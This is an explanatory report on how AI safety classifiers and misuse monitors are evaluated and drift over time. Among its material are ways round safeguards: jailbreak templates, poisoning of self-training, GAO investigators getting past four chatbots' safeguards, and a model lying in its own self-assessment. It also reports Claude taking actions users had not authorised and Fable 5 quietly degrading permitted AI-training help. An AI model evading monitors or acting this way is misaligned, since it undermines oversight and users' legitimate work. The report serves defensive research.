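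The classifier had flagged 456 of the other conversations that the judge flagged. If all 456 flags were correct, its recall was 85%. But clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations and found self-harm content in six, which suggests about 200 cases in the full 20,000. With 80 misses, recall would then be only about 60%. Because this estimate is based on just six cases, the true figure could be much lower, or as high as about 80%.

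Rarity also reduced precision in the random sample. The judge flagged all six harmful conversations and 5 of the 594 others. Its false-positive rate was only 0.8%, but its precision was 55%, because harmful conversations were about as rare as false alarms.

Some of the misses came from wording that no list of phrases would cover. One user had made up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The classifier missed later messages written only in the code, although the chatbot recognised it. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data. The two months of data also can't show whether the classifier was getting worse, because the researchers raised the threshold for clinical review in December after the judge had flagged more conversations than clinicians could handle.

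Publicly reported failures are another source of real conversations. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot had embarrassed or harmed the organisation running it, and wrote a corrected version of each. They then ran both versions through ten moderation systems and three general language models. These are some of the results:

| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
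|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The scores are low partly because more than a third of the failures involved false information, which most moderation systems aren't built to detect. The general models, by contrast, received a list of the hazards to look for. The test also favours systems that can't process a whole conversation, because a flag on the user's message counted as a success in the original versions, but the researchers checked only the chatbot's messages in the corrected ones. The published "false-positive rates" are actually the share of flags that were wrong. LLM Guard's is 40%, but it flagged 51% of the corrected conversations. The cases are few and were all chosen for their publicity, so the results are weak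 evidence about ordinary traffic, but they show that many well-known failures would have passed a standard content filter.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Measuring how a detector's accuracy changes over time requires dated examples. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real messages from WildChat with their original dates.

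Most of the jailbreaks are reconstructions. About 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on templates, reusable texts with a gap for any harmful request. Archived copies of the site record the votes but not how often anyone used each template, so Piet and colleagues simulated usage by drawing ten templates at random for each day. Half the time, the chance of drawing a template depended on its total votes, to imitate novices who pick something popular. The other half, it depended on how quickly the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They treated the day a template's vote total peaked as its first appearance, and filled each gap with a different harmful request. Another 900 or so jailbreaks come from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites, and 54 come from WildChat itself.

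Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks from prompts alone. They did not retrain it, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, with the false-positive rate held at 0.1%.

They then tried self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels. Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and the team added them to the training data, treating its labels as correct, and trained a new detector. Over the whole period, this cut misses from about 4% to 0.3% at the same false-positive rate. Retraining each week on the true labels did no better. After the first month, the detector kept up with the changes without any new human labels.

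The method was much less reliable under other conditions:

| Labelled data at the start | Retraining | False-positive rate | Recall, fixed detector | Recall, own labels | Recall, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
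| One month | Weekly, final layer only | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With only a week of labelled data and retraining every two months, self-training did not help, while retraining on true labels still worked well. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the prompts, to save computing, also failed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed detector's 98.0%. Uncertain prompts are the most likely to be mislabelled, so selecting them concentrates the errors. Active learning also selects uncertain items, but it works because people then label them. Piet and colleagues ran most of these variations only once, and the fixed detector's recall had a margin of error of two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

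The data are probably easier to classify than real traffic. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 74 templates, or about 40 copies of each. Once a detector has trained on a few copies of a template, later copies differ from them only in the request. Piet and colleagues also discarded more than 1,000 role-play prompts that each worked for only one purpose, although real attackers use such prompts. They assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

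Repeating the study with newer conversations is hard. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in WildChat's traffic after September 2024 that coincide with a surge of repetitive, apparently automated messages. Removing the obvious ones shrinks the spikes by more than half, but traffic remains abnormally high. A few automated programs could therefore change a detector's flag rate on these later logs, even if people were using chatbots the same way as before.

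### Why self-training needs gradual change

Suppose each prompt has a position on a line. Harmless prompts start at 0 and harmful ones at 10, so the detector puts its boundary at 5. Each week, both groups move down by 3. After one week they are at −3 and 7. The old boundary still separates them, and a detector trained on the labels it produces moves the boundary to 2. After the second week the groups are at −6 and 4, so the boundary at 2 still separates them, but the original boundary at 5 would pass both.

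If both groups had moved by 6 in a single week, the boundary at 5 would have labelled every prompt harmless. Retraining the detector on those labels would have produced the same result, however many unlabelled prompts it used.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, turned this idea into a theorem. It applies to classifiers that draw a straight boundary and assumes that the share of harmful examples stays the same. If ρ is the furthest that any example moves in one round and m is the margin that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples, then after T rounds

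loss ≤ β^(T+1) × (starting loss + sampling error)

β = 2 / (1 − ρ/m)

The loss here counts examples that are too close to the boundary as well as those on the wrong side. The theorem requires ρ to be smaller than m, which rules out sudden jumps. The theorem also shows how errors can build up, since wrong labels in one round produce a worse classifier to label the next. Even if the examples hardly move, β is about 2. A starting loss of 0.1% then gives an upper limit of 6.4% after five rounds and more than 100% after nine, ignoring sampling error. Kumar and colleagues prove that the error can in fact grow exponentially. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a bound that grows only roughly in proportion to the number of rounds times the average shift.

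Weekly retraining for nine months takes about 39 rounds, far too many for the first bound to guarantee anything. The theory explains why the method can work, but operators can't use it to guarantee that the method will work.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on dated photographs of American high school students. A classifier trained to identify gender in pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period and 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised this to 77%, while self-training through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%. Gradually mixing in pictures from the final period, without the years in between, didn't help, because the pictures added were still just as different from the early ones.

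A new jailbreak can spread from a few users to thousands, but its wording is completely new from the first day. Self-training probably worked on the 2023 data because new templates resembled old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise them. Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from their timeline. Among the attacks that got harmful replies, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

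### Finding new attacks through their outputs

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, which starts from the main model's replies. A new jailbreak may not resemble anything in the training data, but if it works, it still produces harmful replies.

The method first runs OpenAI's moderation tool on each reply and continues only if the tool flags it. A language model then separates the user's prompt into a template and a harmful request. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small chatbot. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. Counting types helps exclude prompts that got a harmful reply but aren't reusable jailbreaks, such as a long prompt that produces the same violent story whatever request the system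 inserts.

Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. On the main timeline, active monitoring was less accurate than the detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Some false alarms came from harmless replies containing words such as "wound" or "abuse".

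Active monitoring also depends on the moderation tool, which may not flag a harmful reply in polite or coded language. Piet and colleagues report that the method did equally well throughout the ten months, but they used the same chatbot the whole time, so their test doesn't show what would happen after an update to the main model. They suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the self-trained detector's data.

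### Continuous retraining in a live product

Self-training is riskier if attackers know about it. They could send harmful prompts that are just mild enough to pass, wait for the detector to learn to treat such prompts as harmless, and then send slightly worse ones. *ADAPT* (2025), which applies self-training to malware detection, describes defending against deliberate poisoning of the unlabelled data as an open problem.

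Sangfor, a Chinese security company, involves people in updating its guardrail partly for this reason. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which the company has used since April 2026. The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that checks single requests and single-turn exchanges. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and an automated check removes bad ones. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with low confidence, along with some easy ones, and trains a new guardrail on these and the data from all earlier rounds. It releases the new version only if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any old one.

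The guardrail's own verdicts therefore decide which examples to keep, but not how to label them. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Ming and colleagues describe six rounds in detail and compare the results with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system that updates itself when prompts look unlike its training data:

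| New threat | F1 before any updates | F1 after its own round | F1 of *AdaptiveGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 99.0% | 18.8% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 99.2% | 70.1% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 86.4% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

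*AdaptiveGuard* did fairly well on disguised requests, but it never updated itself for the two kinds of misinformation because their wording was not unusual. Evasive wording produces harmful content in ordinary language, so a system that updates only when text looks unusual will not adapt to it.

Before any updates, the guardrail caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play. After the update rounds covering these two categories, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and wrongly flagged under 2% of the role-play. Over all six rounds, its scores on six general safety benchmarks improved or fell only slightly, so the updates don't seem to have damaged its other abilities.

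Full retraining may not always be necessary. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a layer that estimates when a safety classifier's verdict conflicts with the operator's policy and corrects the verdicts most likely to be wrong. When traffic changes, the system updates this layer first and fine-tunes the classifier only if that fails within a set number of labels. In tests on three classifiers and two datasets, the layer caught as much as 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed.

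Sangfor reports that its own system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help from April to June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and the attack went to staff after two failed rounds. Sangfor gives no precision or flag rate for live traffic. Its count also includes only threats that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure how much harmful content got past both the guardrail and the staff.

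## What operators and auditors report from live systems

### Flags, bans and appeals

A chatbot company can count the conversations its classifiers flag, the accounts it bans and the users who appeal, but it has no direct way to count the harmful replies that nobody flagged. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that from January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

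Anthropic therefore reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure measures the share of bans that were wrong, because few banned users appealed, and those who did probably had better cases than those who didn't. Some bans may also have been unrelated to harmful content, because Anthropic can ban accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. The almost eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or a wave of fake accounts, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

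In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). About 84% came from matching users' uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and 13% came from a classifier that looks for new ones. The count doesn't include new images that the classifier missed.

Investigators can find some of what classifiers miss. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for each account, which can reveal misuse that looks harmless one message at a time. Staff also look for unusual spikes in activity and watch hacker forums. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate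 how common misuse is.

Some operators lack a dedicated channel for reporting AI errors. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) describes an inspector general's review that found no such channel for chatbots at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of flags, which Anthropic has had since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

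The method needs little computing because the main model has already processed the conversation and kept the results in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a short answer. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports less than 2% extra computing. A separate safety model that rereads the whole conversation can use nearly a quarter of a system's computing.

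Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. Claude first learned to imitate assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had applied the full safety rules to many conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correctly identifying violations, their categories and its own refusals, and for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%.

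These percentages measure agreement with another classifier. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment caught none of the ones it missed, self-assessment's true recall would be about 62%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because a conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm even if it is harmful. Claude also learned the task from a stronger model's assessments, so the test may not reveal mistakes Claude inherited.

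When harm is rare, a 1% false-positive rate also means most flags are false alarms. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

Suppose the team reviews any account with three flags in a day. A harmless user with 20 conversations would reach three flags by chance about one day in 1,000, while someone with five harmful conversations would do so 93% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a toxicologist who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more.

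Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 describes one case in which a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to NCMEC. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group automating romance and investment scams with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Self-assessment also revealed attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases where Claude took actions that users hadn't authorised.

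These discoveries show that the older methods missed a lot, but not what fraction they missed. Comparing the results of two detectors gives a rough estimate. Suppose the older classifiers flag 400 harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 300, with 200 in common. The older classifiers caught two thirds of what self-assessment found. If they catch two thirds of all harmful conversations, there are 600 in total, and both detectors missed 100. The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to miss the same conversations, as they might with evasive wording.

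### Whether a misled model can judge itself

One argument for self-assessment is that the judge has the full context and improves with the main model. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same 1% false-positive rate. When Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category barely fell. A classifier that needs no labelled examples of a harm would be useful when outputs change. But Claude had probably learned a lot about fraud and hacking from its general training, so the result may not extend to a harm that its general training didn't cover.

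O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has misled Claude into helping may also mislead it about whether helping was harmful. A separate moderation model understands less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already misled it. O'Shei expects operators to use both self-assessment and independent controls.

Research on other models makes the objection plausible. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes the abstract of a paper on "self-jailbreaking" in several openly available reasoning models. After harmless training in mathematics or programming, these models sometimes invented innocent explanations for harmful requests and appeared to regard the requests as less harmful. A little safety training prevented this. Karne's finding that softer wording misled both Gemma and the probes that used its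 activations also supports the objection.

An overall recall of 78% could hide this problem. For example, Claude might refuse 70 of 100 harmful conversations and answer the other 30. If it flagged all 70 refusals and 8 of the 30 answers, its overall recall would be 78%, but it would have caught only 27% of the conversations in which it did harm. Claude records whether it refused, so Anthropic could calculate recall separately for refused and answered conversations.

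The scam case is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because Claude's assessments led Anthropic to the group even though Claude had apparently written code for it. But deliberate deception would be harder to detect, because a model that hides its intentions in a reply could also lie in its assessment.

Self-assessment worked much less well as a live filter, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in Anthropic's test. An attacker who gets blocked also learns which request triggered the block and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where users can't see the verdict. This can stop misuse that continues for days, but not before the first harmful reply reaches the user.

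Using the main model as the judge also makes it harder to track accuracy over time. If flags double after an update, the new model may be writing more harmful replies, judging the same replies more strictly, or attracting different users. Running an unchanged text classifier before and after the update can help distinguish these causes, provided people also label a sample.

### False alarms after the launch of Fable 5

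Operators learn about false alarms mainly from the users who notice them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some of its safeguards were invisible. If a user asked for help with training advanced language models, Fable 5 gave worse answers with no notice to the user. Users whose requests were flagged by mistake could easily have blamed the model's ability, and would have had no reason to report a false alarm.

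Understanding AI describes the strong reaction. AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned". Anthropic changed the policy within days and began telling these users when it switched them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made the errors easier to notice, but users with legitimate requests still got the weaker model.

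The question "What is protein?" had triggered a similar switch but soon received a normal answer. Anthropic may have fixed that question, changed a threshold or retrained a classifier. One successful retry can't show which, and it is weak evidence that false alarms became rarer overall. Some false alarms are inevitable because Anthropic's policy is to send a large fraction of ambiguous biology requests to a weaker model.

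The 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show how often harmless conversations were switched on Fable 5, because the Sonnet 4.5 classifiers covered only weapons and the main model was different. To measure that, Anthropic would need people to review a random sample of the switched conversations and estimate the total number of harmless conversations.

False alarms also harm some users more than others. In *The safety penalty*, a post from the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to attacks. Bianco is writing about advanced models in general, but defenders often ask about the same techniques as attackers, so a classifier's false-positive rate can be much higher for defenders than its overall rate.

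### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse can't be detected in any single conversation because each request can look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Several requests together can reveal a pattern that no single request does. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.02%. If each further request of this kind is independent evidence, the chance rises to 9% after ten requests and 77% after 15. But the system can calculate this only if it has a record of the earlier requests.

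For this reason, Anthropic began keeping conversations for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, had rules that made this difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes an alternative designed with more than 100 of them. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public test of the system on November 23.

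When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team reads the transcripts, decides whether the misuse is real and reports back to Anthropic. This should work well if someone is using stolen credentials, because the customer will want to know. It offers less protection if the reviewers are involved in the misuse.

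The arrangement protects privacy but makes it harder to collect labels. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. Customers' reports of how many flagged cases turn out to be real can still help it estimate precision, but to estimate recall, it would also need customers to label a random sample of the conversations that the system didn't flag.

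The missing data is also unusual, because it comes from organisations such as banks, law firms and healthcare companies, whose drug-safety reports or legal evidence may resemble harmful content. A classifier trained without this data could do badly for the same reason that IBM's self-harm detector missed most of the harmful messages in company logs. Developers can write synthetic versions of these documents, but they can't compare them with the real ones unless a customer agrees. As a practical compromise, customers could run a shared set of test cases and report only the error counts.

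### Covert tests by a government auditor

Auditors can look for harmful outputs that guardrails miss by trying to elicit them. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two tests concerned mass-casualty attacks, and two concerned attacks on the electrical grid.

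Each platform produced the plans in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the information feasible after doing its own research and interviewing experts. The information wasn't new, but GAO found that the chatbots could assemble it in hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removed content and suspended accounts, but its investigators got past them all. Counting triggered safeguards would have been misleading, because each system detected some danger and still released harmful information.

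Some of the enforcement also came too late. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that one company suspended GAO's account after the testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

The result also depends on whether reviewers judge each response or the test as a whole. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and that three fell short of its current policy, which means more than 99% were acceptable. GAO counted the whole test as a failure for ChatGPT.

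GAO ran only one test on each platform. It assigned the scenarios at random and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies, which have all changed their products since. The guardrails failed in all four tests. That is a small sample, but if attempts to bypass them succeeded less than 47% of the time, four in a row would succeed less than 5% of the time.

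The tests also covered whole products, so they can't show whether the failures came from the classifiers or from the main models' safety training. An outside auditor would need the classifiers' scores to tell the two apart. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* recommends testing companies' monitoring systems separately, but the CeSIA researchers had no access to those systems.

### Traffic that no classifier checked

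A classifier can also miss harmful content because the content is never sent to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a failure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. The lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

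The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no flags to review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

The accuracy of the classifiers was irrelevant to this traffic. Across a whole service,

share of harm caught = coverage × recall

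Coverage here is the share of harmful traffic that reaches the classifier. A classifier with 95% recall and 90% coverage catches 85.5% of all harmful traffic. Benchmarks measure only recall, so a classifier can score perfectly and still miss harmful traffic that never reaches it.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the lapse. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that a manual review of the remaining 62 found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

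The review is good evidence that obvious misuse was rare. However, it relied on another classifier, which checked people's messages instead of Claude's replies, so it could have missed a mildly worded request that led to a harmful answer. Anthropic could carry out the review only because it had kept the transcripts.

Monitoring the flag rate for each traffic source separately might have exposed the lapse much earlier. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, so zero flags would be an obvious warning. If a new source has too little traffic for this check, an operator can regularly send known harmful test messages through every route and confirm that the system blocks and logs each one.

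Operators also need a complete list of routes. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, left out the contractor platforms. After separate incidents involving unauthorised access to computer systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending background monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its advanced agents.

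## Tests of methods that warn when a classifier is no longer reliable

An operator can tell that something has broken if flags stop altogether, but will find it harder to notice that a classifier still runs but misses more harm than before. Researchers have tested automatic warnings that need no labels and ways to make labelled checks cheaper.

### An alarm on the scores

The simplest warning compares a classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a version that starts by freezing a sample of scores from ordinary traffic as a reference. A sliding window then holds the latest 100 or 200 scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. After each arrival, the monitor calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

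D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores and 70% of the recent scores are at or below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 0.25. D is the largest gap at any score.

Two samples of the same traffic always differ a little, so D is rarely zero. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

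Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. Leong combined four classifiers with five kinds of change and ran each combination 40 times, for 800 runs. A run succeeded if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change produced no alarm. 86.8% of runs succeeded. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change.

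All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the failures were false alarms, not missed shifts. The table gives the average number of shifted items before the alarm, and the share of unshifted streams that set it off:

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed languages | Harm buried in long text | Known jailbreaks | Attack suffixes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
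| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

The false alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts. An operator who checks 100,000 prompts a day, the equivalent of 200 streams, would get about four false alarms a day at the lowest rate and 19 at the highest.

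Real traffic is also more varied than the harmless prompts in these streams. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a harmless mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. The test left out harmless prompts that DeBERTa had scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the original alarm level might do even worse in use.

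### Changed scores and lost accuracy

The alarm detects a change in scores, which can happen without a loss of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would still have set off the alarm.

The results for the long texts show that the alarm depends little on whether a text is harmful. The test software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long texts contained only harmless padding. For all four classifiers, the alarm still came sooner on these texts than on paraphrased harmful prompts.

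The opposite error is worse. If harmful text in a new style gets the same low scores as harmless text, D doesn't change and, as the theory predicts, no other calculation on those scores can reveal the problem. In tests of deliberate evasion, the alarm usually failed on the classifier under attack. Comparing that classifier's scores with a second classifier's helped unless the attacker had targeted both.

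Rare harm is also hard to detect this way. In one test on DeBERTa, the alarm level was 0.292, so about 30 of the latest 100 scores had to change before the alarm went off. Increasing the reference from 100 scores to 500 lowered the level to 0.187, so about 19 scores had to change. In IBM's chatbot logs, 0.445% of messages concerned self-harm. If that share rose tenfold, only about 4% of scores would change, too few to set off the alarm at either level.

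A method called CUSUM adds up small deviations over time instead of judging each window separately. In Leong's simulation, when a steady 4% of items were shifted, it detected the shift after about 930 items. But its false alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic approached 100% in one run and rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, a contradiction Leong did not resolve.

Sandoval and Topcu built an alarm that comes closer to measuring accuracy. It monitors their correction layer's estimates of how likely each verdict is to be wrong, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. This matters because a harmful reply that the classifier misses doesn't change the number of blocked replies. They tested the alarm on prompt–response pairs checked by Llama Guard 3, gradually adding one of ten types of harm that the layer had not trained on. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at which point the new type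 made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

That is still about 26 times the share of self-harm messages in IBM's logs. The method also needs access to the classifier's activations, and its error estimates come from old labelled examples. Sandoval and Topcu warn that accuracy can change while the counts that the alarm monitors stay the same.

### Conformal prediction as a rule for abstention

Unlike an alarm, conformal prediction is a way to decide which verdicts are unreliable. For each item, it produces the set of labels that the classifier can't rule out, and the classifier abstains unless that set contains exactly one label.

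The operator starts with n labelled examples and a tolerated error rate ε. For each example, the operator subtracts the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1, so a large result means a bad mistake. The cutoff q is then

q = the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest result

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and a tolerated error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest result. If q is 0.7, a label stays in the set when its probability is at least 0.3. A reply with a 95% probability of being harmful keeps only the label "harmful", so the system flags it. A reply with a 60% probability keeps both labels, so it goes to a person or a stronger model.

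If new items come from the same source as the labelled examples, the prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, averaged over all items. When only 0.445% of items are harmful, the sets for all the harmful items could omit "harmful" and the method would still meet the 90% target. Using separate cutoffs for harmful and harmless examples, as Han and colleagues do in their label calculation, avoids this problem.

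The guarantee no longer holds after a shift. A possible repair is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic:

weight(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Nobody knows these probabilities, so Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, converted its output to weights, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

The method failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so with only a few hundred examples, the regression could separate old from new perfectly. It estimated that every old example had almost no chance of appearing in the new traffic, and each one received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the ranking unchanged, so the repair had almost no effect, and it produced no error message.

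A control test showed that the regression can reach high accuracy on its training data without any shift. Leong randomly divided one set of Text-Moderation embeddings into two groups. The regression separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data but did little better than guessing on new data.

Principal component analysis reduces the number of dimensions by keeping only the directions in which embeddings vary most. Keeping 32 directions raised the share of sets containing the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, the weights collapsed again for both.

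Leong measured this recovery only on known jailbreaks. The labelled examples were all harmless and the shifted ones all harmful, so the test changed the type of content as well as the wording. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained. A classifier that always kept both labels would have perfect coverage but would send everything to reviewers.

### Reasoning models that run out of tokens

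Some classifiers fail by producing no verdict. Operators who use a reasoning model as a judge may cap its total tokens to save money. If the model uses all of those tokens on hidden reasoning, it returns a blank answer.

Three older models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave no valid scores on 100 prompts each when capped at 16 tokens. With a cap of 500 tokens, each model gave valid scores on 99 or 100 of the prompts and ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

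The effect of a blank answer depends on the software that processes it. Leong's program recorded blanks as the highest possible risk, so several models at first appeared to flag everything. A program that treated blanks as safe would have let every harmful prompt through with those models.

Testing the token cap only on simple questions can hide failures to return a valid score. Leong found that o3 needed 46 tokens to answer half of the simple harmless prompts, but 117 to answer half of the harmful prompts with attack suffixes. At 70 tokens, the fitted curve implies valid scores for about 98% of the harmless prompts, while o3 answered none of the ten harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference.

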